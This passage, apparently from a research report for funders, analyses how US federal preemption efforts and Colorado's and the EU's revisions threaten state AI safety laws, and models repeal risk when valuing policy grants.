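The state laws that matter most for AI safety are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three address catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the main duties they impose. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit these risks. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents,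 such as the theft of a model's weights. California gives them 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois also requires outside audits.

### What each kind of federal action can do

A federal statute can end many state laws at once, and its wording determines how many. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) compares phrases that Congress might use. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI would displace any law with a connection to it, while a ban on laws that "expressly" regulate a subject would displace only those that name it. A draft bill from June 2026 used "specifically regulating", which is narrower than "relating to" and broader than "expressly". No existing preemption statute contains that phrase, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it.

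Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. The Supreme Court did this when it reviewed California's ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban was in effect such a regulation. A state probably couldn't save a rule about training AI models by rewriting it as a rule about selling them.

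An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, but it can direct government lawyers to sue, agencies to withhold grants, or officials to start drafting a bill for Congress. An agency can issue a policy statement on which state laws it thinks federal law already displaces. The courts can reject that view, and the state can keep enforcing its law in the meantime.

A lawsuit can block a law completely, though usually only in one state. A ruling against a common feature, such as mandatory disclosure, would also endanger similar laws in other states. Pending lawsuits also put pressure on states. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on the suits against it.

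### From a ten-year ban to a federal minimum

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Bullock notes that it would have replaced them with essentially nothing. Negotiators cut the period to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, as the Future of Privacy Forum confirms.

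This version of the moratorium had become unpopular, but the 99 senators who voted to remove it didn't necessarily all oppose preemption. One of them, Republican Marsha Blackburn, later drafted a bill to create "one federal rulebook for AI". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, her draft would also have imposed a duty of care on AI developers and required protections for children.

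Republican leaders in the House tried again in late 2025, this time through the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it often carries measures that would struggle to pass alone. The leaders dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The task force's lawyers can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is unlawful for some other reason.

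The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. California's and New York's frontier laws are likely candidates because they depend on mandatory disclosure, although the order singles out only Colorado's law.

States with laws on the list would lose access to federal broadband money not meant for building networks. Federal agencies also had to consider attaching conditions to their other grants. A state with a listed law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money, which would leave the law in place but without effect.

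The order required the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This step threatens incident-reporting rules more directly than any other in the order, but the commission would need authority from Congress to displace those rules.

Finally, the order required Trump's advisers to draft a legislative recommendation. It barred them from proposing to override state laws on child safety, data centres or state governments' own use of AI, but it did not protect laws on catastrophic risk. The White House published the resulting framework on 20 March 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that only Congress could enact.

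Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The draft combined preemption with new federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

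Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have owed similar duties to the federal government instead of to the states. The draft would also have displaced California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI content. Bullock thinks it would have displaced still more state law, almost certainly including Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

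On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the FTC's view that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. This theory comes from Trump's December order, which told the commission to explain when state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It poses little threat to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't change a model's outputs.

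The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC statement was still a proposal in late November.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on 23 July. Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would preempt state laws on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still pass laws that apply to businesses in general, regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

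The clause would displace the core duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act: safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three subjects. New York's requirement that large developers file ownership details might also survive. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for preemption.

The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which leaves some doubt about existing laws because "new" could mean created after the federal act or going beyond it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, but a court would give more weight to the bill's text than to a sponsor's summary.

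The bill could also leave gaps between the state duties it ends and the federal duties it creates. The preemption clause has no delayed start date, but large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal safety framework. The clause covers incident reporting by any company that builds an AI model, while the federal reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. So a state couldn't require incident reports from the developer of a small but dangerous biological model, and federal law wouldn't require them either. The 2023 order had a lower threshold for biological models.

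A Commerce Department official could raise the bill's computing and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. This power might help keep the bill from covering harmless models as computing gets cheaper. It would also let an unsympathetic administration reduce the number of companies covered without asking Congress to repeal anything.

In November, Trahan called for floor preemption, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, as in the June draft, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Whole laws are harder to compare, because one may have a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. Comparing them provision by provision would avoid some disputes, but someone would still have to decide what counts as more protective.

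| Text | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Federal replacement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Would have barred both before they became law, for ten years and later five | None | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365 | None directly; disclosure duties exposed to lawsuits and funding pressure | None yet | In force |
| March 2026 framework | None unless Congress acts | A "minimally burdensome" standard | A recommendation |
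| June 2026 draft | Core duties displaced for three years | Similar duties, plus licensed auditors | Succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |
| FTC statement | Little | None | A proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Core duties displaced with no end date | Similar duties, licensed auditors and emergency powers | Not passed |
| Floor version of the FRONTIER Act | Only weaker provisions displaced | Federal duties as a minimum | Under discussion |

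### The case for one standard and the case for the states

In his December order, Trump argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate companies beyond their borders. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors likewise promise uniform rules instead of a patchwork of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

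This argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. The heaviest duties apply to a few very large companies, and Bullock describes the transparency provisions in the three states as substantially identical. A company can meet all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. The burden is modest so far, but it would grow if many more states passed laws with conflicting definitions.

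The federal government's greater capacity is a better reason for a national law. Under Illinois's law, AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and no agency has explicit power to write detailed standards for them. Bullock fears that auditors would compete by being lenient. California has a similar problem with safety frameworks. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general framework, and the state has no realistic way to require more detail. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these documents and license auditors. The federal advantage depends on the department using its powers, which Bullock considers far from certain.

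Supporters of state authority point out that states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the current minimum for AI rules into a maximum. Bullock also thinks losing future state laws would matter much more than losing existing ones. The frontier laws of 2025 and 2026 were a foundation for later laws, and more capable models may make stricter ones politically possible in 2027 or 2028.

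Much of this disagreement depends on how often Congress would update a national law. States would lose little by giving up their powers if Congress revised the law every two years, but if it acted only once, a compromise written in 2026 could govern much more dangerous systems for a long time. Congress's recent record suggests the second outcome is more likely. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The close-vote evidence also suggests that policies tend to stay in place after interest fades.

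Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on a subject only if it creates strong federal rules on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act is much closer to this than the moratorium was, although it falls short on smaller models. Floor preemption would leave states more power, because they could set stricter rules than the federal ones, but it would help companies less, since they might still face several standards.

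### The new Congress and the courts

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (NPR, *Democrats win the Senate, setting up divided government*, 2026; Bracy, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, 2026). Republicans keep control until the new Congress begins in January 2027. If H.R. 9925 doesn't pass before then, it will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again to revive it. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), records no action after the House referred the bill to committee on the day of its introduction.

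Frank Pallone, who wants to "rein in Big Tech", is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the bill has been pending. A broad moratorium therefore has little chance of passing the House in 2027 or 2028.

A floor version would have an easier start in the House but would still need Republican support. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end debate under current rules, and then Trump's signature. In his December order, Trump called for a national framework that forbids state laws that conflict with the order's light-touch policy. A bill that protected the strictest state laws would be hard to reconcile with that. A new AI scare might change Trump's mind, as Mythos seems to have done on testing.

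Divided government mostly protects state laws from Congress, as it seems to protect other existing policies. It restrains the administration less, since the administration can still sue states and put conditions on grants. By late November, neither the task force's lawsuits nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on preemption. A ruling against one state could come at any time, including in the two years when Congress is least likely to pass a preemption statute.

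The administration can also influence bills that haven't passed. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer interviewed by Bracy, said it had helped stop AI bills in states such as Utah and Florida. Such opposition lowers both P, the chance that a grant secures a law, and μ, the rate at which missing rules come into force, so a grant is less likely to succeed but worth more if it does.

### How much the failed attempts reduce the estimated hazard

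Congress passed no law displacing state AI laws in the 17 months after the Senate vote, but this is weak evidence that those laws are safe from preemption. If the hazard of federal preemption were 0.5 a year, there would still be a 49% chance of no preemption in 17 months. At a hazard of 0.05 a year, the chance would be 93%. A funder who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put about 65% on the lower one.

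The annual hazard of preemption is roughly the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Two attempts a year with a 10% chance each give a hazard of about 0.2, the same as one attempt with a 20% chance. Repeated failures suggest that the chance of success is low, but repeated attempts show that powerful people want to preempt these laws and will probably try again.

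The attempts have also changed too much to be counted as failures of one policy. The moratorium offered states nothing in return for their powers, while the FRONTIER Act offers federal safety duties and has sponsors from both parties. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in an op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". Such a bill may be more likely to pass than the moratorium was, but it would also do less damage to the substance of state rules.

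A funder could use a low rate for preemption by statute in 2027 and 2028 and a higher one from January 2029, when another party might control the government. The length of preemption also matters, because a three-year ban may only suspend a state law that stays on the books. If the law would otherwise bring equal benefits each year for twenty years, the suspension removes 15% of the total. If the benefits are instead spread evenly over only the next five years, a suspension within that period removes 60%.

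### Many state laws, one federal decision

Passing the same rule in several states protects it less than it seems to. Suppose five states have an incident-reporting law. Over four years, each legislature has a 5% chance of repealing its own law, and Congress has a 30% chance of displacing all five. Each law then has a 66.5% chance of surviving (0.95 × 0.7).

As with executive orders that depend on the same election, the shared risk raises the chance of a total loss to 30%, compared with 0.4% if the risks were independent.

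The value of the extra laws depends on whom they cover. Frontier developers operate nationally, so once one state requires them to report incidents, an identical requirement in a second state may reveal few new faults. The second law is then useful mainly as a backup in case the first is lost. In this example, one law gives a 66.5% chance that some state still requires reports after four years, and five laws raise it only to 70%. If the risks to each law were independent, a second law alone would raise it to 89%.

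Additional state laws can still be useful in other ways, such as by adding stronger powers, covering companies that other states' laws miss, or showing officials elsewhere that a rule works. But each new law gives companies more reason to ask Congress for a single standard. Whether that is good or bad for safety depends on what the standard contains.

### When a federal law keeps the substance

A federal statute can end a state law while preserving much of what it achieved. According to Bullock, some transparency provisions in the June draft come almost word for word from SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the US think tank CSIS, also identifies the core elements of state frontier bills as inspiration for a possible federal law. This is much stronger evidence of influence than the loose similarities between the 2023 and 2026 executive orders.

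Congress might have acted without the states, even though the draft copies text from their laws. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos motivated her to support the draft. The state laws may have supplied only the wording, in which case they should get credit only for making the federal rules better or quicker to write.

Suppose a state's incident-reporting law leads to two repairs a year for three years, and Congress then replaces it with a national duty that leads to 2.5 repairs a year. The table shows what the state law adds over ten years, depending on what Congress would have done from year three without it.

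| Federal duty if the state law had never existed | Repairs the state law adds over ten years |
|---|---|
| The same duty, with 2.5 repairs a year | 6 |
| A weaker duty, with 2 repairs a year | 9.5 |
| No duty | 23.5 |

In all three cases, a record of state laws would show a law that lasted three years. An estimate based on that lifespan alone would be six repairs, which is correct only if Congress would have imposed the same duty anyway. The estimate would also be six if Congress had overridden the state law without replacing it.

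The evidence so far best fits the middle row, because the state laws clearly shaped the draft but Mythos gave Congress a separate reason to act. A state law could also have a worse outcome than any in the table if it provoked Congress into a broad ban that ended other useful laws. Funders can't control how Congress reacts, but they can favour state rules with clear definitions and workable deadlines that Congress could copy into a national law.

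## Colorado and the European Union changed their AI laws before they applied

Even without preemption, legislators can undo much of their own law before it applies. Colorado and the European Union adopted broad AI laws in mid-2024 and gave companies time to prepare. Colorado then replaced its law with a narrower one seven weeks before the start date, and the EU postponed its law's requirements for high-risk systems six days before the first were due to apply.

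### How Colorado replaced its AI law

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination rather than catastrophe, but it used many of the same tools as the frontier safety laws, including risk management, published statements and reports to the government.

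Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law on 17 May 2024. The General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives 1 February 2026 as the start date for the law's main duties. The legislature later postponed that date to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, notes that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer.

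Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* shows that legislators were deliberating on the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 12 May. Polis signed it on 14 May, just under two years after the original.

The 2024 act may technically have been in force for six months. The section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* that repeals and replaces it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Read literally, this means companies had the old duties from 30 June 2026 until the end of the year, and only the court order and Weiser's promise protected them from enforcement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 act "never implemented", which is the better description for estimating its effect.

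### What Colorado dropped, weakened and kept

In both acts, a developer makes or sells the system and a deployer uses it to make decisions about people.

| Duty in the 2024 act | Outcome | What the 2026 act does |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and deployers take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Dropped | Leaves discrimination to existing law |
| Deployers run a risk-management programme | Dropped | No equivalent |
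| Deployers assess each system's impact and review it every year | Dropped | No equivalent |
| Developers and deployers report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | Dropped | No equivalent |
| Developers and deployers publish a summary of their high-risk systems | Dropped | No equivalent |
| Companies tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system | Dropped from this act | A separate 2026 act covers chatbots |
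| Developers give deployers documentation | Weakened | Covers uses, training data, limits and instructions, but no longer has to support an impact assessment |
| Deployers tell consumers that a system is involved in a decision | Kept | Accepts a prominent public notice; deployers must explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Consumers can correct wrong personal data | Kept | Similar right after an adverse decision |
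| Consumers can appeal to a human where technically feasible | Kept, with changes | Applies where "commercially reasonable"; the reviewer must be trained and able to overrule the system |
| The attorney general alone enforces the act | Kept, but weaker until 2030 | Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first |

The new act drops the duties to look for problems before they hurt anyone. It keeps most of the rights people can use after a system has helped make a decision about them. Developers still have to disclose the risks they know of, but deployers no longer have to do the assessments that might reveal new ones.

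The dropped reporting duty is the closest match in the 2024 act to the hypothetical incident-reporting rule. A grant that had produced this duty would have achieved nothing through it, because the duty was removed before it applied. If a grant had instead produced the right to correct personal data, that right would have been delayed by only eleven months.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points to new accommodations for health care, insurance, credit and education. For instance, most organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt except when they make employment decisions. But the new act is stricter in one respect, because a developer or deployer can no longer use a contract to pass the cost of its own discriminatory use of the technology to the other.

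### Retreat or refinement

Commentators disagreed about whether Colorado had given up or improved its law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) emphasised how much narrower the new act was. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argued that the state had shifted its focus from the technology to the outcomes it produces.

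The bill's history gives some support to the second interpretation. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, lawmakers had been trying to revise the act since Polis signed it, and the replacement had broad support in both parties. Supporters of the original act also helped write the replacement. Five of the nine legislators named as sponsors on the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) also sponsored the 2026 act, including Senator Robert Rodriguez, who led both.

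"Refinement" fairly describes the changes to the consumer rights, some of which are now more precise, but not the removal of the prevention duties, which the legislature didn't replace with anything similar. Companies still have some reason to test their systems because they can face discrimination claims under older laws, but they had that reason before 2024 too.

The narrower act might last longer, since it had 45 sponsors and the original had nine. If so, Colorado gave up some of the original's duties for a more durable law, and whether that was good for a funder depends on which duties the funder wanted.

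### Colorado's law is still changing

The new act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day its duties begin. His department published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least twelve more months after the final rules appear. In its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber expects those rules only shortly before the start date. Consumer groups, including EPIC, pressed for stronger rules.

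The department kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. The Chamber correctly objected that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general, but the promise and the budget both suggest light enforcement for now. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the act's first year, enough for about 0.4 of a full-time employee.

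In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's lawsuit was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the lawsuit could delay the new act as well. In late November the act was still due to take effect on 1 January.

### The EU's staged timetable

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to apply in stages over the following three years. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed some of these dates. The table draws on the text of the Omnibus and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

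| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful uses; staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but a weaker training duty |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
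| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

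The duties that matter most for frontier safety were not delayed. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission notes that most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice for meeting these duties. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) confirms that enforcement began on schedule.

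The headlines about delay therefore make the AI Act's rules for frontier models look less durable than they are. But the delay is serious for those who funded work on hiring software or medical AI.

### What the Omnibus changed besides dates

The text published in the European Union's Official Journal also changed what several duties require. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. AI in machinery moved largely out of the Act, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules by August 2028. If it does this well, those rules will preserve the protection.

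Some changes made the Act stronger. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained detailed powers to investigate and fine the companies behind certain AI systems. Legislators also added the ban on "nudification" apps, which make realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that can easily be used for it because they lack reasonable safeguards.

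The ban started to apply less than five months after the legislators signed the Omnibus, so they can make a rule apply soon after signing it when they want to. But a day after it began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

The high-risk duties will also take time to have their full effect after they apply. A system on the market before the start date is exempt until its developer significantly changes its design, and new units of the same model are exempt too. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If companies replace their designs at a steady rate and each design stays on the market for four years, only a quarter of systems would be covered after the first year. Over the first four years, the duties would produce half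 the benefit they would with full coverage. In the formula for a grant's value, b(t) would start near zero and rise.

### Why the two laws changed

Businesses objected to both laws. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* says that businesses in Colorado criticized the broad risk-management duties and impact assessments. Colorado later removed those duties. By December 2024, seven months after Polis signed the 2024 act, the software trade group BSA had already marked up a copy, which is on the Colorado General Assembly's website.

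Federal pressure contributed to Colorado's rewrite but can't fully explain it, because legislators had wanted to revise the act for more than a year before Trump's December 2025 order singled it out. The lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the content, since the replacement was moving through the legislature within days of the court's order. Even the effect on timing is uncertain, because the act's 30 June start date would have forced a decision that spring anyway.

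The EU's official reason for changing its law was that preparations for it were late. Companies were still waiting for technical standards that would tell them how to meet the high-risk duties, and several countries were late in setting up supervisory authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says these delays made compliance a heavier burden than expected. General-purpose models had a code of practice instead of standards, which may be one reason their dates didn't change.

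Missing standards are a good reason to postpone a duty, but they don't explain why legislators weakened the training requirement. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) places the Omnibus in a wider programme to simplify regulation and make Europe more competitive. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the Omnibus through Parliament, described it as extending timelines while preserving the Act's architecture. If the standards are ready in 2027 and governments still ask for another delay, the shortage of standards was not the main obstacle.

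The reason for a delay helps predict what will happen to the law next. A delay caused by missing standards should end once the standards are written, but one caused by opposition from companies or governments may lead to another. If the sponsors have second thoughts, the law loses the people most likely to defend its original text. Colorado had a mixture of these causes, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

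Executive orders are at risk of repeal mostly from a new president, but neither of these rewrites fits that pattern. The same governor signed both Colorado acts. A demanding procedure gives little protection when all the institutions involved want the change, and the EU's Omnibus took effect only about eight months after the Commission proposed it.

### Years in force start at application

Colorado's 2024 act was signed almost two years before its replacement, but its main duties were never enforced. Years in force count only from the date a rule applies, so a rule can be lost before then without having produced its intended benefit.

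Suppose a law has a two-year gap between signature and application, and a 20% chance of repeal in each of those years. Out of 100 such laws, 80 would remain after one year and 64 after two:

chance of taking effect = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

In the value formula, S₁ therefore starts at 0.64 instead of 1. If the law would last ten years on average after that date, then at signature its expected time in force is 6.4 years. The counterfactual S₀ may also have risen above zero by then, because another government could have adopted the rule.

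A one-year delay adds another 20% risk of repeal and reduces the share of laws that take effect from 64% to 51%. The effect is larger if the benefits have a time limit. If a funder cares only about the first five years after signature, and nobody repeals the law once it applies, a two-year gap before the law applies means it is expected to be in force for 0.64 × 3 = 1.9 of those years. With a three-year gap, this falls to 0.512 × 2 = 1.0, so the one-year delay removes nearly half the value.

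Colorado shows how delaying a law gives its opponents another chance to fight it. The act originally required companies to comply from 1 February 2026. The lawsuit, the court order and the rewrite all came in the five months that the first postponement added. Even without the postponement, the act might not have survived, since xAI could have sued earlier, but legislators would then have had to take away protections that people already had.

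The risk of repeal may be higher before a law applies than after. Companies that have not yet paid for compliance have more to gain from repeal, and a duty that doesn't yet apply has not created the kind of defenders that Foster describes. The risk also seems to concentrate near the start date, when leaving the law unchanged would have immediate consequences. Colorado and the European Union both made their changes within seven weeks of a deadline.

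The 20% rate is illustrative, and these two laws can't be used to estimate the real one. Colorado and the EU are included here because they changed their laws, so treating them as a sample would overstate the risk. Within the AI Act, the duties with gaps of six and twelve months applied on schedule, while the high-risk duties, with gaps of two and three years, did not. This is consistent with long gaps raising the risk, but legislators probably gave the hardest duties the most time, and hard duties would attract requests for delay whatever the length of the gap.

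A shorter gap also has drawbacks. If the EU had kept its August 2026 date, many companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, so the delay may have lost much less than sixteen months of full benefit. A better use of research money may be to fund the missing preparation, through grants for technical standards, model forms or advice to new regulators. These grants can remove a legitimate reason for delay, although they will do little to dissuade opponents who would want a delay anyway.

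## Putting repeal risk into a grant estimate

Evaluators of policy work have often accounted for both the risk of repeal and the chance that a policy would have passed later anyway by crediting a win with a fixed number of years of benefit. Rethink Priorities' *Historical farmed animal welfare ballot initiatives* counts only the animals that each of four US ballot measures helped in its first four years. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, used shorter periods in its early climate research. It credited one group with bringing rules on US coal plants forward by 18 months, and another with bringing an international forest scheme forward by one to two years.

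The evaluators knew these were guesses. Rethink Priorities lists the years of credit among the things that are hard to assess. It also compares ballot measures with campaigns aimed at food companies "per year of impact", which ignores how long the effects last. On that basis, the three measures that covered hens were 44% as cost-effective as the company campaigns at improving hens' lives. The measures would be more cost-effective if their effects lasted more than 2.3 times as long as those of the campaigns. Freitas-Groff's half-life of 50 years makes that possible, but nobody has a comparable figure for company pledges.

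A speed-up assumption also doesn't account for whether the policy works once adopted. The forest scheme was meant to pay rainforest nations for reducing deforestation. SoGive's *Why we think the Founders Pledge report overrates CfRN*, a critique by another charity evaluator, points out that recorded payments covered just under 4% of the reductions that the UN had approved. Brazil, which had produced over 90% of the reductions, then cut its spending on preventing deforestation by 95%. The charity behind the scheme objected that the record left out other payments. The scheme remained part of the Paris climate agreement throughout, so a count of its years in force would have shown no problem. In the formula for a grant's value, this kind of failure lowers b(t), the risk the policy removes each year.

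### Estimates that put odds on repeal

Founders Pledge later replaced the fixed period with explicit odds. *All In* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a 50% chance of surviving each four-year term for rules that a US administration can make alone and for laws that need only a simple majority in Congress. It assumes a 90% chance for laws that need 60 Senate votes. These odds imply half-lives of 4 years and about 26 years for uninterrupted survival.

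They applied the odds to Trump's plans to remove climate regulations. A later president could restore the regulations, so they counted all the extra emissions through 2028, half of those from 2029 to 2032 and a quarter of those from 2033 to 2035. This lowered their central estimate of the extra emissions from 1.84 to 1.20 billion tonnes. For gas exports, they assumed a 50% chance of persistence through the first term and 80% for each later term, which reflects that rules seem less likely to be repealed as they age.

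AI funders could easily copy this method, but they should be careful with the odds. A 50% chance of repeal per term suits a rule that the other party has promised to end, because that party has an even chance of winning the White House and would almost certainly repeal the rule. It is much too pessimistic for a typical executive order, which has an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full term. The odds also cover only whether a policy survives. Ackva and colleagues ask separately whether other funders would do the same work, but that doesn't show whether a later government would adopt the same policy.

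Joel Tan's work on soda taxes for CEARCH, a research and grantmaking organisation, provides both a repeal rate and an adoption rate. For an early estimate, Tan divided the number of repeals by the total number of years that jurisdictions had the taxes, which gave a repeal rate of 0.5% a year. In *Deep Report on Diabetes*, Tan (2023) estimates that a country has about a 1% chance per year of introducing the tax, based on the historical record. If the two rates are constant, a successful campaign adds 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years in force on average. Ignoring later adoption would give 200 years.

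### What AI policy estimates leave out

Public estimates for AI policy are much rarer. One of the few detailed ones concerns a political donation instead of a research grant. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimates that electing Bores, a New York legislator, to Congress would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, by about 1 in 5,000. The estimate multiplies four guesses:

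- Wise US government decisions on AI would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points compared with unwise ones.
- Congress accounts for 10% of those decisions, weighted by importance.
- Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI.
- Bores's influence outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary, would double the total.

None of the four is about how long a law would last, although the 2% might allow for it implicitly. Suppose half of the benefit came through legislation and only 60% of that half survived repeal. The estimate would then fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 6,250. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the 2%, which could easily be several times too high or too low.

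In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the part of Neyman's estimate that runs from donations to the election result, using ranges instead of single numbers. The middle half of the range for the cost of a one-point gain was $36,000 to $380,000. Dickens noted that a full estimate would also have to model how representatives affect legislation and how legislation affects risk. Repeal belongs in those later steps, which nobody had modelled.

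A reader commenting on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* called public calculations this thorough "vanishingly rare" and said nothing Open Philanthropy publishes is nearly as thorough. One reason is that so many of the inputs are guesses. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), a discussion of whether anyone evaluates AI safety charities the way GiveWell evaluates global health charities, a contributor said that readers would disagree widely about the inputs and that changing them would radically change the results. The contributor knew of only one earlier set of models, from 2021.

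This is a fair reason to distrust the final number, but the estimate should still include duration, which is one of the few inputs with real data behind it. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to decide how much risk reduction a funder should demand for its money, rates natural experiments as an "unlikely" method. That seems right for the whole chain from grant to catastrophe, but close votes already provide a natural experiment on how long a policy win lasts.

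### Choosing a hazard rate

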